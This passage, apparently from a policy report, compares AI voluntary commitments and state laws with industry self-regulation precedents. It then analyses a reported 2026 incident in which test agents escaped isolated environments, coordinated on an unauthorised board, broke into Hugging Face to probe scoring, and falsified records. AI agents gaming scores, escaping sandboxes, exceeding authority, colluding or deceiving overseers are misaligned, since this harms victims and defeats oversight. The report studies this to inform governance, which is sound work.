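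Some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox calculated each factory's emissions as

*E* = Σ *w*_c × *e*_c

where *e*_c is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that the factory released, and *w*_c is 1 divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. That size is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a factory of the same size and type would normally emit that year, and measured how far the real figure was above or below the estimate.

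Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme started, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and did so faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. One possible explanation is that the programme shifted public pressure from members to non-members.

A second statistical model, which compared each firm only with itself over time, showed no significant effect in either direction. But few firms joined or left during those years, so the model had little data on the effect of membership. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed it up.

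The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study von Knebel wrote to draw lessons for AI standards, reports that the lack of firm enforcement had hurt the programme's credibility and that evidence of its effect on safety remains mixed.

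### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

Teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other nuclear companies, inspected each site every two years and graded it from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's insurer also looked at the grades and charged badly run plants more.

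INPO kept its reports from the public but told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for instance, its inspectors found a pattern of safety failures, and employees were sleeping on the job. The regulator ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

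According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the nuclear industry later had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and its rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, also found it a success. In one respect, this evidence is weaker than the evidence on chemicals, because INPO's effect is hard to isolate. Every nuclear operator belonged to it, so there were no nonmembers to compare them with, and the federal regulator tightened its rules after the same accident. Critics have also questioned whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

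INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked. Its inspectors knew how to run a reactor, and it paid them as well as the industry did. Its member companies hardly competed with one another. A regulator that could close plants also backed it, which mattered because antitrust law often prevents companies from punishing each other for breaking a collective agreement.

Voluntary schemes without that kind of support have sometimes failed. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after the banks had misjudged their mortgage investments.

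### Predictions for AI

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes have three things in common: outside pressure, such as a threat of government regulation; clear and impartial checks on members; and a forum for changing the rules. Together with the history of the two industries, this suggests four predictions about voluntary commitments on AI:

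1. Large and well-known companies will sign first, and some poor performers will sign to share their reputation.
2. Companies will keep promises that are cheap or good for business, and neglect those that are expensive and hard for outsiders to see.
3. Signing will change little unless informed outsiders can check what companies do and somebody can penalise them.
4. Commitments will weaken when the threat of regulation recedes.

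AI companies compete much harder than electricity companies did, which makes voluntary commitments less likely to succeed. But only a few companies build frontier models, and by Olson's reasoning a small group of large firms has less trouble with free riders.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, and protect their model weights. They also promised to reward people who reported vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, research AI's risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. The promises were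 meant to last until regulation covered the same subjects.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were narrower and more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

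### How well they kept the promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. They searched for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

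| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 percent. (Adobe's score may be a misprint, since the averages in the paper are correct only if Adobe got 50 percent.) The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers.

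Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored higher than two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The second figure cannot be right, because the average would be only 21 percent even if the other five companies had all scored two-thirds. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government in a way that met the researchers' standard.

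Every company, by contrast, published what its models could do. Companies also averaged 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many got full marks only because they made no models that produce either. Among the eight that did, the average was still 84 percent, the best result for any commitment.

This fits the second prediction fairly well. Telling customers what a model can do helps advertise it, while guarding the weights against theft is expensive and outsiders can't see it. But some of the low scores have explanations other than broken promises. Describing defences in detail helps thieves, and several of the low-scoring companies hardly develop models of their own. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, so some companies may have kept the others without leaving public evidence.

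### What happened after Seoul

The Seoul promise was easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework. Twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025, but several had not. xAI published a draft in time for Paris and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment, but the company replied that it was honouring the commitment.

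A company could keep the promise with a weak document. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83 percent for keeping its White House commitments, while SaferAI gave OpenAI's safety policy 33 percent when measured against what a risk manager would want. The two scales differ, but the gap suggests that vague commitments are easy to keep. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since companies had to have a plan for reducing waste but could choose how much to reduce.

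### Where the predictions went wrong

The first prediction was only half right. Large and famous companies did sign first, as in the chemical industry. But the first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, so the early signatories do not look like poor performers using the commitments as cover. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably suited the commitments better from the start. However, King and Lenox measured pollution, while Wang and colleagues measured published evidence, and a company can publish a great deal and still build the most dangerous models.

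Free riding was also less common than a simple reading of Olson would suggest. Twelve companies published frameworks even though nobody could fine them for failing to do so. The four highest scorers satisfied more than 70 percent of the White House indicators. Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly cite this, although Olson's theory can explain it by the companies' size.

Nobody has tested the third prediction properly. King and Lenox had emissions figures for members and non-members from before and after the programme began. Wang and colleagues had no baseline or comparison group, and they acknowledge that the companies might have done the same things without promising anything. Researchers could not repeat the chemical study for AI because no law required developers to report a measure comparable to pounds of arsenic emitted.

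The fourth prediction has some support. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and federal regulation became less likely. The late and weakened documents from several companies came after this, as did Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. But competition also intensified over the same period, so either change could explain what the companies did.

So the older research predicted the general pattern well. Compliance was patchy, checks were weak, and results were poorest where outsiders could see least. Some first-principles researchers knew such research existed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to fund case studies of standards in other industries, and von Knebel's study of Responsible Care was one of the results. The study described weak enforcement as an early obstacle for Responsible Care, and the White House commitments had no mechanism for monitoring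 compliance.

### From promises to law in the states

Voluntary rules can become a draft for legislation. Von Knebel describes how the chemical industry added a Security Code to Responsible Care after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and how that code prepared the way for federal security standards at chemical plants. The government adopted the industry's risk tiers and its assessments of each site's weaknesses. Something similar happened with AI in the American states.

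California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting.

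Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025, and Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, was a lead writer. It relied heavily on history. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer and hid the evidence for decades. Oil companies made accurate internal forecasts of global warming while publicly casting doubt on climate science. The early designers of the internet paid little attention to security, and later engineers found it hard to add. The report recommended disclosure, whistleblower protections, third-party checks and a system for reporting incidents.

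The report used old cases as the critics of first-principles research had wanted. The tobacco and oil cases are of limited use, though, because those companies concealed what they knew, and a disclosure law cannot make an AI developer reveal dangers it has not discovered.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois added a law on audits in 2026. None of the main duties in these laws was new.

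| Duty | What the AI laws require | Older American example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Factories have reported toxic emissions since 1987 |
| Incident reporting | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; 72 hours in New York | Nuclear operators must report an emergency within an hour |
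| Whistleblower protection | California developers may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger | A federal law has protected nuclear workers since 1978 |
| Audit | Illinois adds audits of frontier developers | Securities laws of the 1930s made listed companies have independent accountants check their books |

Congress created the Toxic Release Inventory in 1986 in response to Bhopal, the same accident that led the chemical industry to adopt Responsible Care. The inventory's compulsory reporting later allowed King and Lenox to show that the voluntary programme had not worked.

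The AI-specific part of these laws is mostly in the definitions. In California, a developer must report an incident if a model deceives the developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A nuclear lawyer could have drafted the reporting deadline, but probably not the description of the event. So far, California's reporting is less useful to researchers than the emissions data, because a safety framework is a text and contains no regular measurement to compare across companies. The state's emergency office is due to publish anonymous summaries of incidents from 2027, which might eventually fill part of the gap.

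### Who pays the auditor?

The older evidence on audits is unusually good. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with the state's regulator on several hundred of these factories. Half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

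Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Illinois and other states can use this result directly, since it concerns the auditor's relation to the client, not what the auditor measures. But the auditors in Gujarat had instruments that could give them the right answer, while even an honest auditor of an AI system could miss the danger. As one commenter wrote under *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, Open Philanthropy's call for studies, people in many industries more or less agree on what counts as safe, but nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe.

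### Government institutes that test models

Public bodies that try to solve this problem themselves are the strongest counter-example to the critics. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a similar institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurements and standards, and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff at both institutes test models for dangerous abilities and try to get past their safeguards, sometimes before release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

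The British and American institutes have no legal power to demand a model for testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test new models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute that access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, which earned them Wang's point for sharing information with government. This is a better result than the chemical industry's experience would suggest. Companies can benefit from government testing because governments know things about nuclear weapons and cyberattacks that private testers do not.

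Such an institute has precedents in other government bodies that do their own testing. Drug regulators mostly review trials that companies have run, but Britain has long had a government laboratory that tests samples from batches of vaccine before doctors can use them. The US Bureau of Mines is an older and closer precedent. Congress created it in 1910 after a series of explosions in coal mines. Its engineers tested explosives that manufacturers submitted and published a list of those safe enough to use underground. Federal inspectors had no right to enter a mine until 1941, and the Bureau gained limited enforcement powers only in 1952.

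The institutes are therefore a familiar type of technical agency, one with expertise but no authority. The history of the Bureau of Mines shows that this stage can last a long time. The institutes' work is less familiar. A Bureau engineer could set off an explosive in a gallery full of gas and see whether the gas ignited, whereas AI testers have to invent the test, decide what counts as a pass, and worry that the model recognises it is being tested.

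Some of the people who could do this came from first-principles research. Paul Christiano, who had defended the companies' safety policies, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Jade Leung, an early member of Dafoe's group at Oxford, became chief technology officer of the British one. Dafoe had predicted in 2020 that most of the field's value would come from having capable people ready when governments needed them, and he was at least partly right. This is stronger evidence that the field trained useful people than that it was right to read so little about regulation.

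### The accord of September 2026

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 29 September he returned to promises, signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

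Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent board committee will oversee the process. Bank supervisors and accountants would recognise nearly all of this. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the accord allows for governments to turn the measures into law later.

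The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways that the older research would recommend. It includes an outside check, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which gives them a forum for changing the rules. But it has no penalties. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

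On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, will also take part. The group has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set deadlines, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date too. Deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, which was often difficult with those made in 2023.

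The choice of auditor matters more than the date. INPO could compare 66 nuclear sites because it graded them all, and chief executives took the grades seriously because their rivals heard them too. If six AI companies each hire a different auditor with a different method, nobody will be able to rank the results. An auditor who finds too many problems may also lose the client, as in Gujarat. The companies could avoid this by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors. Nuclear operators have shared INPO's costs in much the same way, each paying according to the number of reactors it owns.

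## Do AI agents pose problems that existing oversight cannot handle?

An auditor can check what a company does, but an AI agent may do things that nobody at the company ordered or noticed. The rules and promises of 2023 to 2025 dealt mostly with models that answer questions, so they offer little evidence on whether agents are a new kind of problem. Most of the evidence on that dates from 2026.

### Relying on someone you cannot watch

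A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose actions it cannot fully observe. In the traditional theory, the agent is a person or a firm. The monopolist in Baron and Myerson's model hides its costs from the regulator, but many agents can also hide their actions.

Suppose a manufacturer hires a salesperson to sell a machine for $10,000. The chance of a sale is 80 percent if the salesperson works hard and 40 percent otherwise, and the salesperson would want $1,000 to make up for the extra effort. The manufacturer cannot see the effort. On a fixed wage the salesperson has no reason to try, but a bonus of *b* makes hard work worthwhile if

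0.8*b* − 1,000 ≥ 0.4*b*, which gives *b* ≥ 2,500.

The manufacturer then expects $4,000 more in sales and pays an average of $2,000 in bonuses. It could also monitor the salesperson. If it catches a slacker with probability *q* and can impose a loss of *L*, hard work pays when *q* × *L* is at least $1,000. With a fine of $5,000, it has to catch one slacker in five.

Neither remedy is perfect. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling used the term "agency costs" for what a principal spends on such arrangements plus what it still loses. A bonus can also lead the salesperson to make sales the manufacturer does not want, for example by lying about the machine. The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

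### Which remedies carry over to AI agents

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, combined this theory with the common law of agency, the rules courts have developed for people who act on behalf of others. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify what the agent may sell, to whom or how.

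Human agents in that position have well-established duties to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, report facts that matter to the principal, and put the principal's interests before their own. They can generally appoint a subagent only with consent or in an emergency. Kolt thinks these duties are a useful guide to how AI agents should behave, including when one agent creates others. But the law does not provide a way to make AI agents follow them. For example, a human agent must disclose what he or she knows or should know, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent knows. Kolt also accepts that adapting the duty of loyalty to AI agents is, in a sense, the alignment problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

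The usual ways of enforcing the standard work badly on AI agents. A bonus motivates only an agent that values money. Developers could program an AI agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter an AI agent, so *L* in the example is close to zero. A principal can dismiss a human agent, but shutting down an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and some agents may resist. Kolt adds that an AI agent often fails because it is bad at an unfamiliar task, rather than because it is disloyal.

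Monitoring carries over better to AI agents. They work too fast, and in too many copies, for people to check everything, and doing so would defeat the purpose of delegating. But agents can record every action they take, and developers can read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which no employer can do with a person. Kolt discusses having other AI agents do the checking, but warns that they may have the same faults.

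The companies that build and run AI agents respond to financial incentives, whether or not the agents do. Liability is one of Kolt's three principles for governing agents, along with visibility into what they do and attention to the interests of people other than the user. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior would identify the principal by looking at who is involved, who supervises the AI agent and who can control it directly. The principal is fairly obvious when a developer tests its own agents, but much less so when a customer runs an agent that one company trained and another adapted.

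### Registration marks for software

Liability depends on knowing whose agent did something. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to a particular AI agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Later that year, Chan, who was at GovAI, and colleagues worked out the idea in more detail in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each identifier would belong to one instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and people dealing with that instance could look up information about it.

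Chan and colleagues compare identifying an AI agent to identifying a particular Boeing 747. Countries agreed in 1919 that aircraft flying between them should carry registration marks. If an inspector finds a cracked part in one aircraft, the registers help the authorities find others of the same type and order checks. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), identification would have similar benefits when an AI agent causes harm, since responders could act against that agent alone. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building on identity systems that websites already use.

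Unlike an aircraft, however, an AI agent may exist only briefly and can be copied a thousand times in a minute. Identifiers also work best for agents that follow the rules. If a smuggler switches off an aircraft's transponder, radar will still show the aircraft, but the internet has no equivalent of radar for AI agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that people could steal the identifiers and that extending them to all software might not be feasible.

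### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, to attempt the 898 tasks in a test called ExploitGym. The agents escaped these environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues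 OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

The motive was a version of Kerr's folly. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks before the incident, and some of these were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but it did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

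OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem, as its two accounts show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to a running test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage find that an intruder has had administrator access to an internal service |
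| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the incident and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

### What had no close precedent

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The claim is the company's own, but earlier cases do look different. In 1988, for example, a graduate student released a worm that spread to thousands of computers and disrupted them more than he had intended, but every copy ran the same fixed program. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, gave one another assignments and changed their plans. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of the 30 randomly chosen agents METR looked at, nine had at some point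 received work traceable to that agent.

Human hackers organise themselves in much the same way, but they intend to break in. In this case, no person wanted the attack, and the company that owned the agents was trying to keep them apart.

The agents also cooperated more readily than Olson's older theory would suggest, since it predicts that each would leave the group's work to the others. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. This may be because copies of one model have little reason to compete, or because some agents had already concluded that the scorer would disqualify them and so had little to lose. A single incident cannot settle the matter. METR's three investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

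Some old safeguards are weaker when agents cooperate easily. A rule that two employees must approve a payment works partly because a dishonest employee takes a risk by asking a colleague to help. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the findings, a reader pointed to one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

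### What a safety inspector would recognise

OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to test the models' full abilities. This made the isolation more important, but agents in separate environments shared a service for installing software, and they turned it into the message board.

Laboratories have had the same problem with shared services. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from drains shared by a government-funded institute and a vaccine company at Pirbright in southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The official review found that the institute, the company and the government had all known the old drains needed replacing, but had not agreed to pay for the work. An inspector with no knowledge of AI could have asked OpenAI what its isolated environments shared and who was responsible for it.

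Anthropic's failure was simpler. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. A developer does not need a new theory of AI agents to check that a machine is offline before a hacking test. This is a routine precaution, like anaesthetists checking their equipment before each session.

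OpenAI also depended on outsiders. Other researchers had written ExploitGym, including its impossible tasks, and another company had made the shared software. Under older safety law, OpenAI could not pass the responsibility on to them. In 1996 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of the chemical company Associated Octel after a contractor's employee was badly burned repairing a tank at its plant. The judges treated the repair as part of Octel's own business, so Octel had to make sure it was safe.

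Whether a company is responsible for its AI agents is less settled, but the argument is old. In an English case of 1834, a judge said that an employer is not liable for a servant who goes off "on a frolic of his own". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that talk of rogue agents could help the company make this defence by distracting investigators from how managers designed the tests. The record supports them, since staff knew about the activity in June and let the test continue. The agents were also still pursuing a score that OpenAI had told them to get, so they do not seem to have been on a frolic of their own.

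Information about the problem also spread slowly. The people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, which is a familiar kind of organisational failure. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection.

OpenAI's record on other incidents may be worse. California's attorney general alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint lists Australian government websites among the targets. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, that some cases involved employees' personal data, and that most had not become public. OpenAI may have notified the victims of incidents it did not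 make public.

Laws on such delays already exist. Since 2003, California has required companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and since 2018, European law has generally given companies 72 hours to tell a regulator. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, which works poorly if a developer does not realise that its own agents are the intruders.

### How companies responded

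Most of OpenAI's remedies were old. It tightened the isolation of its tests, added overlapping security controls, and began writing rules on who must hear about an incident and who can stop a test. It also delayed some training. The newer remedy was a large expansion of automated monitoring, in which AI systems read the models' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved the monitoring with hindsight, so this is weak evidence of how well it would catch something unfamiliar.

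An incident on 20 September was a better test of existing oversight. California alleges that an agent got out of its environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. It had also said that it was still working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answered. Nuclear reactors have long had systems that shut them down without waiting for an operator.

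OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood, investigate at its offices for six days. They took no payment but accepted computing credits they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the events in May, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR said the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admitted that, when deciding what to write and redact, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

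The comment on LessWrong called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence and writes its own reports. American law keeps those reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigating the cause of a crash does not turn into a dispute over who should pay. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a milder proposal from METR, under which companies would log incidents and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings.

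In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme giving METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. This goes further than the August investigation. However, Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material.

### How governments responded

American officials have mostly used powers they already had. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues also list actions by the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general, and separate actions by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

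California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an offence from medieval England that once covered acts like blocking a highway. The state wants a court to order changes and to fine each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The order could matter much more, since a judge could require safer testing. OpenAI rejects the accusations and objects that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. METR has some evidence that the problem is widespread, having documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

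The AI Act gave the European Commission a new legal tool. The Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Legislators wrote the Act around products for sale, and it generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so some lawyers doubt that it covers these incidents. OpenAI never intended to sell the most dangerous agents. A Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, Hardwareluxx reports. So far the Commission has only asked for information.

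### Did anyone see it coming?

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too quickly for people to intervene, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later described a machine that works against its overseers. About ten years before the incident, OpenAI itself published an example of a program that cheated at a boat-racing game by circling to collect the same rewards, never finishing the race. By January 2025 Kolt could cite experiments on secret collusion between AI agents.

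People who reasoned from the expected properties of AI were closer to the truth about whether computers would act on their own than some lawyers who reasoned from existing cases. In 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that, outside science fiction, a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own", which was a fair description of the computers she knew.

Their foresight had led to some useful tools by July 2026, but few were mandatory. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning, mainly when staff used them for programming, but not in most of its research. Identifiers would probably not have stopped the attack, because agents acting without permission have no reason to carry them. But they might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery of the connection. The companies confirmed the connection by comparing evidence from their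 separate investigations.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI came closest to providing a usable rule, since it requires developers to report some losses of control. But one of its definitions covers only losses of control that kill or injure someone, and the attack did neither. The rule on models that deceive their developers might apply, since METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records during a test of hacking ability, not of deception. But it is unclear whether the falsification raised the risk of catastrophe enough to count, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.
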